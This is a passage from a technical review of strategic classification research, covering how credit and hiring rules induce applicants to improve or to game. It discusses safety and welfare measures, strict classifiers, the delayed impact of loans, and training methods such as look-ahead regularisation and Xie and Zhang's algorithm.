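| Taiwan: aged 25 or under, and older | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Taiwan: college or graduate school, and high school | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Taiwan: married, and not married | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Adult: aged 35 or under, and older | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Adult: Western countries, and elsewhere | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Adult: at least high school, and less | 0.20 | 0.77 |

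Every group improved in these datasets, but the theory does not guarantee this, because equal costs do not rule out harm in general. Some gaps were large, and the limit is a poor guide to their size. In the Taiwan data, the education groups have the highest limit, 0.52, but the smallest gap, 0.05.

The assumed costs of changing each feature matter a great deal. Adult's 14 features include age and country of origin, and equal costs make these as easy to change as working hours. When Bechavod and colleagues drew the costs at random instead, one age group in the Taiwan data became less qualified. The paper identifies this as the younger group in one passage and the older group in another. It also describes drawing each entry of the cost matrix from between −1 and 1. Taken literally, that would nearly always give some changes a negative cost, which the model does not allow. The run illustrates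 that harm is possible, but it is little evidence of how common harm is.

The researchers calculated every response in these experiments, so nobody learned from a friend or changed anything. Real people might imitate accepted people who resemble them instead of estimating weights, as in *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026). Someone can copy a successful neighbour without knowing which of the neighbour's features mattered.

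### Safe but unequal

A rule can leave no one worse off and still help one group far more than another. Suppose two groups find all changes equally hard, and each knows about only one feature, different from the other's. If the true weights of those features are 0.1 and 0.995, the accurate rule improves the first group by 0.01 and the second by 0.99.

Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, extend the model to people who receive a noisy signal about the weights. The decision-maker controls the noise. People start with a belief based on what their group knows, and the signal shifts it. If all changes are equally hard for both groups, the gap in average score gains is at most

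σ²/(γ² + σ²) × the length of the true weights × the overlap proxy,

where σ² is the variance of the noise and γ² measures how unsure people were to begin with. With full disclosure, σ is zero and the gap disappears. If the signal is as uncertain as people's earlier beliefs, the limit is half of what it would be without any signal.

Disclosing the decision rule does not remove gaps that arise because one group can change more easily than another. That group also makes better use of what it learns about the rule. Avasarala and colleagues find that the gap in gains after effort is often smallest when the decision-maker reveals only part of the rule.

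One of their illustrations, in which people take the noisy signal at face value, shows why that is a doubtful reason for secrecy. With full disclosure, the low-cost group gains 0.375 net of effort and the other group gains 0.167. At a noise level of about 0.67 the groups are equal, but each gains only about 0.03 because both waste effort on features that hardly count. The results are purely theoretical and cover only linear rules.

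### Could a bank check for safety in advance?

Xie and Zhang's Theorem 4.6 is meant to identify when a rule that maximises improvement is certain to be safe, whatever the population and the costs. It requires either the conditions of Theorem 4.1 or agreement about direction. The second option means that wherever a person might move, no feature may raise the score as that person estimates it while lowering true qualification, or the reverse. In symbols, for every feature i,

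∂h/∂xᵢ × ∂Q/∂xᵢ ≥ 0,

where Q is the person's estimate of the score. Example 4.2 fails this test, because the line keeps rising after h has started to fall.

A rule can pass the test and still leave some people worse off. In the second row of the table on openness, the conditions of Theorem 4.1 hold because quality is linear, everyone knows the full rule and the bank could have chosen the true weights. The directions also agree, since income raises both the score and quality, while borrowing has no effect on quality, so its product is zero. Even so, the traders lose 0.06. If borrowing instead slightly lowers quality, with a true weight of −0.1, both directions strictly agree and the traders still lose 0.05.

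The proof treats each feature separately and leaves out costs that link features. For example, a trader who cuts borrowing accepts some loss of income, even though the rule rewards income.

The direction test does work when the effort needed to change each feature is separate. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) studies such a case. Each feature takes its own amount of effort per unit to change, more of a feature never lowers qualification, and the bank never gives a feature a negative weight. Applicants just below the threshold raise whichever feature adds most to their score per unit of effort, and stop when they reach the threshold. Since nobody lowers any feature, nobody becomes less qualified. The paper's experiments used only features whose estimated effect on qualification was positive, which leaves out humps like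 the one in Example 4.2.

A bank can easily work out the slopes of its own score. It would need a survey to find out what applicants believe about the score, and the user study by Ebrahimi and colleagues suggests that many would misjudge the weights. The slopes of h are harder still to work out, because the bank needs them for combinations of features that perhaps no past applicant had. Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot use data from before deployment to test their assumption about qualification. A direct test would need the outcomes of people who had already responded to the rule.

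The direction test is therefore more useful for rejecting a rule than for approving one. If repayment in a bank's records falls beyond a certain number of credit lines while the score keeps rising, the bank has a warning before it deploys the rule. Even if the records contain no such conflict, some applicants may still end up worse off, because they move beyond the range of the data or because improving one feature worsens another.

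## Is it worse for people to be rated too low or too high?

Xie and Zhang's measure of agent welfare counts only under-rating, but there is also a case for treating over-rating as worse. If people can truly improve, a bank that sets its standard slightly too high may make no mistakes, while one that sets it slightly too low leads people to reach only a level at which they still default.

### Why a strict rule can make fewer mistakes

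*PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies people who respond to a rule only by genuinely improving. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard theory of how many examples a learner needs.) In its model, a person is either qualified or not, and can change their features only within a limited range. As in the game of Hardt and colleagues, people move only if the bank rejects them and they can reach features that it accepts. They know the bank's rule but not what makes a good borrower. The bank makes an error when its decision does not match whether the person is qualified after the move. If a person could reach several sets of accepted features, the model assumes they move to the one that is worst for the bank.

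Suppose people repay if their financial health, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least 0.5. People are spread evenly along the scale and each can improve by up to 0.1. The bank has to estimate the cut-off from past cases and may get it wrong.

| Bank's threshold | Errors if nobody responds | Errors after people improve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 5% | 15% |
| 0.50 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.55 | 5% | 0% |
| 0.65 | 15% | 5% |

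With a threshold of 0.45, the bank wrongly accepts people between 0.45 and 0.5. People between 0.35 and 0.45 improve only to 0.45, so they default too. With a threshold of 0.55, people just below it improve a little to reach it, and those who started between 0.45 and 0.5 become good borrowers. In general, the bank makes no errors if its threshold is at least as high as the true cut-off and exceeds it by no more than the distance people can improve.

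This makes a perfect rule much easier to learn. The bank can set its threshold at the lowest level among past customers who repaid. It then needs only one past case between 0.5 and 0.6, and 29 random cases give it a 95 per cent chance of having one. In ordinary learning, where people stay as they are, a finite sample brings the error close to zero but can't guarantee zero error.

Attias and colleagues acknowledge that their error count leaves out two effects of setting the bank's threshold at 0.55 when the true standard is 0.5. People between 0.5 and 0.55 are already qualified but have to work for a loan. People between 0.4 and 0.45 could have reached the true standard but don't try, because they cannot reach the bank's. Rejecting them counts as correct because they remain unqualified.

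### Learning a strict rule from past cases

With more complicated rules, the bank may be unable to find one that is strict enough. Attias and colleagues give an example in which everyone between 0.25 and 0.75 on a scale is qualified, except at a single point. People outside that range can move anywhere on the scale, while people inside it can't move. One bad point would hardly matter in ordinary learning, but here all the outsiders may move to it if the bank's rule accepts it. The bank's data will almost certainly not contain the point, and if the bank must use a rule that accepts one or two intervals, its expected error is at least 25 per cent.

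Sharma and Sun (2025), in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*, found that learning can succeed however people are able to improve if and only if two conditions hold. First, the available rules must not be too flexible, which ordinary learning also requires. Second, whenever the past cases include an unqualified person, one of the rules that fit those cases must be the strictest, accepting only people whom every other fitting rule accepts. Rules that set a minimum and a maximum for each feature meet both conditions. With such rules, the bank chooses the narrowest ranges that include all its good past customers.

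If the bank may use any rule, it can be stricter still and accept only people whose features exactly match those of a past customer who repaid. Sharma and Sun prove that this works well if nearly every qualified person can reach such a match. Nobody unqualified gets a loan, and errors fall as people become able to change their features more. With gaming, errors usually rise instead, because people have more ways to mislead the bank.

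However, the rule needs a lot of data. If people are spread evenly over eight features, halving the distance they can move raises the number of past cases that guarantees a good result at least 256-fold.

Past cases can also be misleading, as when a weak student passes because the exam happened to cover the part they had studied. For rules based on a weighted sum, Sharma and Sun address this by accepting only people who pass every rule close to the best estimate. Under their assumptions about the population and the errors in the records, this method exactly matches the best possible rule once there is enough data.

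They also study a bank that learns from one applicant at a time. The bank accepts a set of features only if a large majority of its candidate rules vote to accept it. If each applicant has at most four alternatives within reach, the majority must be four-fifths. With 1,000 candidate rules, one of them correct, the bank then makes at most 34 mistakes, however many applicants it sees. With a simple majority, it could keep making mistakes forever.

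### Strict rules when people can also game

These results assume that every change is a genuine improvement. Keziah Naggita dropped that assumption in experiments for the 2026 thesis *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*. Three of the four datasets were real: the Adult income data, law school records, and OULAD, which records whether students passed their courses. Naggita divided the features into those that people can improve and those they can only game. A neural network rejected some of the simulated people, who then changed both kinds of feature to get accepted. Each feature could move only within a limit r, and only changes to improvable features counted towards a person's true qualification.

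To make the network stricter, Naggita increased the training penalty for wrongly accepting someone relative to the penalty for wrongly rejecting someone.

| Data | Penalty for wrong acceptance ÷ penalty for wrong rejection | Correct acceptances per wrong one | Share of accepted people who are unqualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1 | about 2.5 | 29% |
| Adult | 1,000 | about 80 | 1% |
| OULAD | 2 | 5.5 | 15% |
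| OULAD | 8 | about 31 | 3% |

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong acceptance does compared with the benefit of a correct one. Naggita considered a decision-maker who gains 1 from each correct acceptance and loses 8 from each wrong one, and so makes a net gain only if there are more than eight correct acceptances for each wrong one. On both datasets, the milder rule in the table produced a net loss and the stricter one produced a net gain.

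A rule can also be too strict. Naggita's simpler measure of success is the number of correct acceptances minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of people. On the Adult data, a group of very strict networks made fewer errors than a group of milder ones but scored lower on this measure, because fewer people tried to reach the standard.

A rule that makes no errors may still leave some people unqualified. In the synthetic data, two networks both reached zero error once people could move far enough, but at r = 4 one scored about 90 per cent on Naggita's measure and the other 100 per cent. Some unqualified people never improved under the first network, so it was correct to reject them. The second had three times the penalty for wrong acceptances, and everyone it had rejected became qualified. More strictness helped here but hurt on the Adult data, so a decision-maker would have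 to test several levels.

Making the rule stricter by increasing the training penalty generally worked better than raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 without changing the network's training. Success was also higher on average when people could game as well as improve. Naggita suggests that gaming can offset a heavy penalty for wrong acceptances, because people who are qualified, or who become so, may use it to get over a bar that is too high.

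The experiments are weak evidence about real improvement. The features treated as improvable in the Adult data include a survey weight, which is the number of people a census entry represents and not something a person can improve. Naggita also took the "true" qualifications from models fitted perfectly to the full datasets. Such a model reproduces the records, but it may not predict well what would happen to a person who changed.

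### People who cannot improve

In the earlier example, suppose that one person in five cannot improve at all, perhaps because they are ill or care for a relative full time. A threshold of 0.55 then wrongly rejects the people in this group who are between 0.5 and 0.55, who make up 1 per cent of all applicants. A threshold of 0.45 still makes far more errors, 13 per cent. The higher threshold is clearly better by error count, but all its errors fall on people who were already qualified and could not improve.

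The same problem affects people with unusual records. Sharma and Sun prove that if people differ so much that nobody can change their features to match anyone else's, the bank has to see every type of person before it can be sure of treating them all correctly. A strict rule rejects any type it has not seen, so the bank never learns whether those people would have repaid and cannot use its data to correct mistaken rejections.

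Attias and colleagues offer a partial remedy for a population with a fixed number of possible profiles. They show that a bank can learn a rule that makes no errors and gives a reachable target to everyone who could become qualified. This helps people between 0.4 and 0.45 in the example, but not those who can't move.

### Raising every score by the same amount

A bank does not always have to under-rate people to make them try harder, because they respond to the slope of the score and not its level. Theorem 4.7 in Xie and Zhang's paper builds on this. If the bank can choose a rule that under-rates nobody and differs, in applicants' eyes, only by a constant from the rule with the largest improvement, it can have the largest improvement without under-rating anyone. (As worded, the theorem promises that the original rule under-rates nobody. This does not follow, since only the raised version does.)

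Take a single feature x between 0 and 1, with

h(x) = 0.5x + 0.2 and f(x) = x.

The score, x, is lower than the true chance of repaying, 0.5x + 0.2, for everyone below x = 0.4. The gap is largest at x = 0, where the score is 0 and the true chance is 0.2. Adding 0.2 to every score would end this under-rating, but a score cannot exceed 1, and x + 0.2 reaches 1 at x = 0.8. Above that point everyone gets the same score, so people have no reason to improve.

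The table assumes that people are spread evenly, that changing from x to x′ costs (x′ − x)², that everyone knows the full rule and that the bank accepts anyone who scores at least 0.5. The last column uses a line with a gentler slope, which never needs a cap.

| | f = x | f = x + 0.2, capped at 1 | f = 0.8x + 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent welfare | −0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Improvement | 0.188 | 0.138 | 0.160 |
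| Share accepted before people respond | 50% | 70% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy before people respond | 0.625 | 0.585 | 0.605 |

The cap reduces improvement by about a quarter. The reduction is smaller when people know only the local slope, with improvement at 0.178, because those below 0.8 do not anticipate the cap. When people know the full rule, the gentler line does better than the capped one because it keeps rewarding people all the way up, even though it rewards each step less.

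With the threshold still at 0.5, the constant also leads the bank to accept people with x between 0.3 and 0.5, which lowers its accuracy. The bank could raise the threshold to 0.7 and accept the same people as before, and agent welfare would still have risen from −0.04 to zero.

If the bank keeps the threshold at 0.5, the people it newly accepts have a 35 to 45 per cent chance of repaying, so most of them will default.

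### Loans that leave the borrower worse off

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, examine what a loan does to the borrower's later credit score. On the American scale from 300 to 850, they assume that repaying raises the score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. If p is the chance of repaying, the expected change is

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150.

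This is zero at p = 2/3. Below that, a loan lowers the borrower's score on average. For the four loan applicants from the earlier example, a loan would have these effects:

| | Chance of repaying | Expected change in credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.2 | −105 |
| Karl | 0.4 | −60 |
| Mei | 0.6 | −15 |
| Tomas | 0.9 | +52.5 |

The rule that gives everyone a score of 1 is perfect on both agent welfare and safety, but the four applicants lose an average of 32 points each under it. Safety doesn't count this loss because it covers only the changes people make in response to the rule, not how the decision then affects them. A bank that maximizes accuracy also does some harm, because it lends to anyone with at least an even chance of repaying, including Mei.

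A bank that maximizes profit is more careful. Liu and colleagues consider one bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, and another that loses ten times as much. The first breaks even on borrowers with an 80 per cent chance of repaying, and the second on those with a 91 per cent chance. A loan lowers a borrower's expected score only if that chance is below two-thirds, so neither bank makes such loans. But both also turn down some people whom a loan would help, such as someone with a 75 per cent chance of repaying, who would gain about 19 points on average.

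Over-rating can therefore help people up to a point. As a bank lends to more of a group, the group's average score rises, then falls, eventually below where it started. Liu and colleagues used this pattern to test two common fairness rules. *Demographic parity* requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. *Equal opportunity* requires it to lend to the same share of the people in each group who would repay.

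They ran the test on the American credit scores that Milli and colleagues later used. When the bank lost four times as much on a default as it gained on a repaid loan, demographic parity made it lend to so many Black borrowers that their average score fell. Equal opportunity did not lower their average, and its effect on them was similar to that of maximizing profit. With the more cautious bank, neither fairness rule lowered the average.

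If a bank systematically underestimates one group, it lends to that group less than it otherwise would, whichever of the three policies it follows. Fairness rules are then more likely to help, because more people in the group would benefit from a loan than the bank's estimates suggest. Liu and colleagues also suggest a more direct policy of maximizing the disadvantaged group's average score while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. The bank would lower its threshold for that group, but never so far that the extra loans did harm on average.

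These conclusions depend on Liu and colleagues' assumption that repaying a loan raises a credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. They did not estimate these figures from the data. If a default lowered the score by only 75 points, a loan would raise the expected score of anyone with a better than even chance of repaying. They also assume that a rejection leaves the score unchanged, because a refused application has a small effect compared with a default, and they show how to include a larger effect. Under their assumptions, a wrong rejection deprives someone who is certain to repay of 75 points, and any other applicant of less, while a loan to someone who is certain to default lowers their score by 150. But a credit score measures only part of a loan's value to someone who needs a car to get to work.

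### When lending to more people also helps the bank

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask whether a bank might itself gain from lending more generously to a disadvantaged group. Their bank gives fairness a weight between 0 and 1 and gives the remaining weight to its own losses. In their main case, fairness means keeping the rejection rate low for the group that fares worse. The bank chooses its thresholds using today's applicants, then meets the same people again after its decisions have changed their scores.

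Their main theorem concerns an applicant on whom the bank just breaks even. If accepting that person makes them, on average, a less costly customer next time than rejecting them would, then a small weight on fairness is a mistake, because some larger weight would make the bank or the worse-off group better off without making either worse off. Lending to this applicant costs the bank nothing on average today. If they repay, they become a better customer, and if they default, the bank can refuse them next time. So for a bank that counts only gains and losses on the loans it makes, the theorem's condition holds whenever repaying raises the borrower's score.

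The borrower cannot escape the consequences of a default so easily. In simulations with the American credit scores, Valdrighi and colleagues kept the penalty for default at 150 points, assumed that a rejection lowers the score by 50, and varied the reward for repaying. The two columns of repayment chances in the table follow from those numbers.

| Points gained by repaying | Chance of repaying at which the expected score stays level | Chance at which a loan is better for the score than a rejection | Fairness weights that are too low | Threshold for Black applicants at the lowest adequate weight |
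|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.80 | 0.53 | below about 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | 0.67 | 0.44 | below about 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | 0.50 | 0.33 | below about 0.27 | about 550 |

With no weight on fairness, the threshold for Black applicants was about 655, and the threshold for white applicants did not change. The bank lost five times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, so it broke even when a borrower had a 0.83 chance of repaying. If repaying raises a borrower's score by only 37.5 points, they need at least a 0.80 chance of repaying for their expected score not to fall. The bank can then lower its threshold only slightly before it starts lending to people whose scores will drop on average. Those people may still do better than if the bank had rejected them, but only because of the assumed 50-point penalty for rejection.

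The result is also less favourable when fairness means equal rejection rates. The bank can then narrow the gap by rejecting more white applicants. In one simulation, the threshold for white applicants rose from about 600 to 700. They were the large majority, and the bank did best after deployment when it put no weight on fairness.

Valdrighi and colleagues also ran a deliberately pessimistic simulation in which repaying never raises a score and defaulting lowers it by 150 points. As the fairness weight rose, the bank lent to more Black applicants who were more likely to default than to repay, and the group's average chance of repaying fell. The bank's profits were no better than with a weight of zero, but its accuracy appeared to improve. This can happen because defaults make some applicants easier to classify. If an applicant has an even chance of repaying, the bank is wrong half the time.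 If a default cuts that chance to 20 per cent, the bank can reject the same person next time and be right four times out of five.

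## How can a rule be trained to balance the objectives?

Training normally adjusts a rule's weights until its predictions match past records as closely as possible. A bank with other goals can add a penalty for each one to the prediction error and train the rule to reduce the total. Rosenfeld and colleagues add one such penalty in *look-ahead regularisation*, which applies when people's predicted responses to the rule could leave them with worse outcomes. Xie and Zhang later proposed a method with separate penalties for low improvement, harm and under-rating.

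### A penalty for likely harm

In look-ahead regularisation, each person has a recorded outcome y, such as a measure of health, and higher is better. The rule predicts ŷ, and training minimises

Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ Σ max(0, yᵢ − ℓᵢ′).

The first sum is the ordinary prediction error. In the second, ℓ′ is a cautious estimate of the person's outcome after they respond to the rule, taken as the lower end of a range that should contain the new outcome with a chosen probability, say 90 per cent. If ℓ′ is at least as good as the recorded outcome, there is no penalty. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts.

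Suppose a patient's outcome is 0.6 now and is predicted to be 0.7 after they respond. If the records include many patients similar to how this patient would be after responding, the range might run from 0.65 to 0.75, and the penalty is zero. If they include hardly any, the range might run from 0.4 to 1.0, and the penalty is 0.2. Training therefore discourages rules that lead people to change so that they resemble few patients in the records, even if the average forecast looks good.

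A second model estimates the ranges. If training used the rule's own predictions instead, it could shrink the penalty by making the rule predict overly good outcomes for combinations of features that appear in no record.

The second model needs to be reliable for the features people will end up with, but most of the records reflect the features they have now. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore give more weight to records that resemble the predicted new features. They set the weights by training a classifier to tell people's original features from their predicted new ones. A record three times as typical of the new features as of the old gets roughly three times the weight. To find the ranges, they either fit many models to resampled data and measure how far these disagree, or fit the upper and lower ends directly.

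The rule determines where people move, their moves determine the weights, and the weights affect the ranges, which determine the penalty on the rule. Because of this circular dependence, the algorithm updates one model at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeats the cycle.

### Tests on wine and diabetes data

Rosenfeld and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data with one feature, where the outcome rises to a peak and then falls, and most people start below the peak. When people took small steps, even an ordinary rule improved their outcomes. With larger steps, the ordinary rule sent people past the peak to worse outcomes, while the look-ahead rule avoided this but was somewhat less accurate. With very large steps, both rules failed because people landed so far from the data that the estimated ranges were wrong.

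The second test used a public dataset on wine quality, with a producer who changes a wine's properties to get a better rating. The rule had to be linear, although quality rises and then falls, or falls and then rises, as two of the 13 properties increase. When the producer could change only some of the properties, following the most accurate ordinary rule lowered average quality and improved only about 40 per cent of the wines. The look-ahead rule improved 100 per cent. A moderate penalty also made predictions slightly more accurate, perhaps because it kept the rule from fitting noise. When the producer could change all the properties, more improvement made predictions less accurate.

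The method did this mainly by changing the weights on properties that the producer could alter, sometimes reversing their sign. It then made up for the lost accuracy by slightly adjusting the other weights. A bank could do the same, but its scores would then depend partly on adjusted weights for traits such as age, which applicants cannot change.

In the third test, the task was to predict how patients' diabetes would progress, and patients could change their body mass index and a blood measure. An ordinary rule gave the blood measure little weight because it is noisy and adds little to the prediction. The look-ahead rule gave it more weight, and outcomes improved more often and by larger amounts, while accuracy stayed about the same.

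Rosenfeld and colleagues estimated the outcomes in these tests instead of observing real changes to wines or patients. They fitted a more flexible model to the full dataset and treated its predictions as the true outcomes. They describe the wine and diabetes results as illustrations only. Like Xie and Zhang, they assume that the relation between features and outcomes stays the same when people change their features. They warn that the method could make things worse if this assumption is wrong.

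### Xie and Zhang's algorithm

The look-ahead penalty compares a new outcome with a recorded one, which works well for outcomes measured on a scale. It works badly for loans, which are recorded only as 1 for repayment or 0 for default. A borrower who repaid already has the highest possible outcome, so almost any response incurs a penalty. A borrower who defaulted has the lowest, so no response incurs one, even if it worsens their prospects.

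Xie and Zhang's algorithm compares probabilities instead, so it needs an estimate of h. It proceeds as follows:

1. Fit a model of h to past records.
2. Predict how each person would respond to the current rule, given what they know about it.
3. Compute four losses. The accuracy loss is the cross-entropy between scores and recorded labels. The improvement, safety and under-rating losses correspond to agent improvement, agent safety and agent welfare.
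4. Add the losses together: accuracy loss + λ₁ × (improvement loss + safety loss) + λ₂ × under-rating loss.
5. Change the rule's weights slightly in the direction that reduces this total, and return to step 2.

When λ₁ and λ₂ are both zero, the rule is trained only for accuracy. Raising λ₁ gives more weight to what people become, and raising λ₂ gives more weight to how the bank rates them now.

### How training changes people's moves

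For step 5, the bank must know how a small change in the rule would change people's responses. Suppose the rule is a logistic score with one feature, f(x) = σ(θx), where σ is the S-shaped logistic curve. An applicant at x = 0 knows only the local slope, θ/4, and the cost of moving to x′ is (x′ − x)². They therefore move by half the slope, or θ/8. If training raises θ from 2 to 3, the score at x = 0 stays at 0.5, but the applicant's move grows from 0.25 to 0.375.

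Whether the longer move is good depends on h. Suppose that, near this applicant,

h(x) = 0.5 + 1.2x − 2x²,

which peaks at x = 0.3.

| θ | Score at x = 0 | Move | Qualification after the move | Effect of a further small rise in θ on qualification, per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.675 | +0.025 |
| 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.680 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.669 | −0.0375 |

The last column is the slope of h at the applicant's new position, multiplied by 1/8, the extra distance they move for each unit of θ. The applicant's score equals their true chance of repaying in every row, so the accuracy and under-rating losses for this person do not change with θ. The improvement loss alone would move θ towards 2.4.

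Other applicants limit how freely training can choose θ, because a steeper rule over-rates some of them more. Someone at x = 0.4 has a true chance of 0.66 but gets a score of 0.69 when θ is 2 and 0.77 when θ is 3.

The goals can also interfere with each other for a single person. Suppose the bank decides that it under-rates the applicant at x = 0 and adds a constant inside the logistic curve, which raises their score from 0.5 to 0.8. The curve is flatter at 0.8, so with θ at 2, the slope falls from 0.5 to 0.32 and the applicant's move shrinks from 0.25 to 0.16. A bank using logistic regression therefore cannot raise scores to end under-rating without also changing people's incentives.

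For applicants who know the whole curve, the moves would be about 0.24 and 0.31 instead of 0.25 and 0.375, and no simple formula gives them. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* gives a method for training rules in such cases. The method treats the response as a constrained optimisation problem and takes small steps to an approximate solution, where gains and costs balance. The implicit function theorem shows how far that balance shifts when the rule changes slightly, so training can account for the response without a formula for it.

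### Outcomes that the bank has not seen

Xie and Zhang's accuracy loss uses people's features before they respond to the rule. A bank that wants accurate decisions after they respond has no labels to train on, because nobody has responded yet.

Shrivastava and colleagues fill in the missing labels using h. Anyone who repaid in the records still counts as repaying after the response. Someone who defaulted counts as repaying with probability

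(h(x\*) − h(x)) / (1 − h(x)).

Ines, one of the four loan applicants from earlier, goes from a 0.2 to a 0.4 chance of repaying, so the formula gives 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. This means that a quarter of applicants like her who would have defaulted would now repay, which brings the total chance of repaying to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. Shrivastava and colleagues draw one random number for each person and use it for every candidate rule, so that no rule looks better just because of lucky draws.

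The calculation needs the true h, but a bank has only an estimate. The paper proves a limit on the resulting extra error, which grows as the estimate gets worse. For a bank that cannot estimate h well, the paper recommends the best rule for a world in which every response is gaming. That rule comes closer to the right answer than the best rule for a world in which nobody responds. With a single feature, the best threshold lies between the thresholds for those two worlds. The paper's assumptions again rule out humps like the one in the table.

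### Learning how people respond

The second step of Xie and Zhang's algorithm uses a *response function*, which takes a person's features and what they know about the rule and returns their new features. In the experiments, Xie and Zhang supply this function themselves. For real use, they propose that the decision-maker learn it from controlled trials by observing how people's features change in response to a rule.

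Ordinary records are not a reliable way to measure how much a rule changes the people it scores. Suppose a bank gives income more weight and applicants' average income then rises by 0.06 on the bank's scale. Wages may have gone up anyway, or the new rule may have attracted richer applicants. In a trial, the bank would explain the rule to a random half of a group and compare the two halves. If income rises by 0.06 among those who know the rule and by 0.04 among the others, the rule accounts for 0.02. If the rule's slope is 0.4 and raising income by d takes an effort of a × d², the predicted rise is 0.4/(2a). Setting this equal to 0.02 gives a = 10.

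One trial of this kind can estimate the cost but cannot show that the model is right. To test the model, the bank has to vary the rule. If the bank doubles the slope, the quadratic model predicts a rise of 0.04. In the simulations by Xie and colleagues that compared chatbot advice with theory, the theoretical applicants respond only to the direction of the slope, so the rise would stay at 0.02. This difference matters a lot for training, because if people respond only to direction, making a rule steeper has no effect on them. The applicant at x = 0 would move equally far with θ at 2 or 3.

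The same simulations show how wrong an assumed response could be. In the loan data, with a neural network as h, the theoretical response to a logistic rule raised qualification by an average of 0.025, compared with 0.092 for simulated borrowers who followed GPT-5's advice and 0.003 for those who followed GPT-4o's. In hiring, the theoretical response put nearly all effort into computer skills and slightly reduced education, while GPT-5 recommended work on both. Average results were closer in most of the other settings, but everyone still made the same changes in the theoretical response, while the chatbots' advice varied from person to person. A rule trained for one kind of response may therefore do little for people who respond differently.

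A trial that ends once people have changed their features shows how they respond but not whether they became better borrowers. Miller and colleagues give the example of a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Contributing may build skill, or skilled people may contribute more. Rewarding contributions improves people only in the first case, but both cases can produce the same records. To distinguish them, the company would have to encourage some people at random to contribute and then measure their skill.

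Xie and Zhang treat controlled trials as indispensable. Miller and colleagues conclude only that attempts to encourage improvement are unlikely to succeed without some causal reasoning, which can also come from assumptions or other kinds of data, and they stress that their results do not prove the task is too hard. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) notes two alternatives in earlier work. One is to learn from a sequence of deployed rules, and the other is to use changes in published rules as natural experiments, as Harris and colleagues do for university admissions. Both were limited to predicting a quantity, such as a grade, rather than making yes-or-no decisions.

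Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study a closely related problem, the effect of a prediction on the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank may charge an applicant with a low credit score a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Applicants with the same features normally get the same score, so the bank cannot use its records to separate the effect of the score from that of the features. Adding some randomness to the scores solves this. Scores that come in steps also solve it in some cases, because nearly identical people can then receive different scores. Either way, the bank must record the scores it gave, as well as the features and the outcomes.

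Trials also have practical limits. People in the comparison group may hear about the rule from friends. Income and education take years to change, and repayment takes even longer, so the bank may have replaced the rule before the results are available.

### Results on three datasets

Xie and Zhang tested their algorithm on synthetic data with a quadratic h, on German Credit and on ACSIncome, a dataset from American census surveys for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. They simulated all the responses and repeated each experiment 20 times. The repetitions show how much the results vary by chance, but not what would happen if people responded differently from how they were modelled.

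Xie and Zhang compare methods by adding up decision-maker welfare, social welfare and agent welfare. On the synthetic data, their algorithm achieved a much higher total than training for accuracy alone. On German Credit, it brought no gain in the total. On ACSIncome, social welfare was 0.40 with their algorithm and 0.12 with accuracy training, but agent welfare was −0.21 compared with −0.16, which means their algorithm under-rated people more.

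Whether the ACSIncome result is an improvement depends on how much under-rating matters. Social welfare rose by 0.28, but under-rating worsened by 0.05. Leaving aside any change in accuracy, someone would prefer the accuracy-trained rule only if they gave a unit of under-rating more than 5.6 times the weight of a unit of social welfare.

The size of the gain should not be taken literally. Safety can only reduce social welfare, so a value of 0.40 means that people's average chance of earning more than $50,000 rose by at least 40 percentage points, which few real policies could achieve. Xie and colleagues used similar census data with a logistic rule and let people change only their education and working hours. Qualification rose by 0.023, about a fifth of what Xie and Zhang report even for accuracy training. The two papers make different assumptions about costs and responses, and these largely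 determine how much people change.

The results on German Credit and ACSIncome also call for caution because h is itself a fitted model, so the reported improvement is its prediction about simulated people with changed features. If h is too optimistic about some unusual combination of features, training will tend to move people towards that combination, since that reduces the improvement loss. Look-ahead regularisation guards against this error by using cautious lower estimates, while Xie and Zhang's losses use the predicted h(x\*) without adjustment. The synthetic data avoid this problem because Xie and Zhang chose h themselves, but they also gave those data the curved shape that their theory is about.

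Xie and Zhang report that the algorithm raised welfare without also producing fairness between groups. This is because each loss is an average over everybody and none compares groups, so training can reduce the total loss by helping the people who are easiest to help.

Equal gains in score would not ensure fairness either. In a simulation by Xie and colleagues of eligibility for public assistance, the theoretical response raised the scores of two age groups by almost the same amount, differing by only 0.002. But when a neural network was used in place of h, the groups' gains in qualification differed by 0.104, about half of the average gain. A bank that wanted equal improvement would need to add a penalty for the gap between the groups in h(x\*) − h(x).

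### Was the comparison fair?

Xie and Zhang tried a range of values for λ₁ and λ₂ and kept those with the highest total welfare, the measure they then used to rank the methods. They fixed the corresponding weight in the rival methods at 0.1. This favors their algorithm because they chose its weights to maximize the ranking measure, and they tried many settings for it but only one for each rival.

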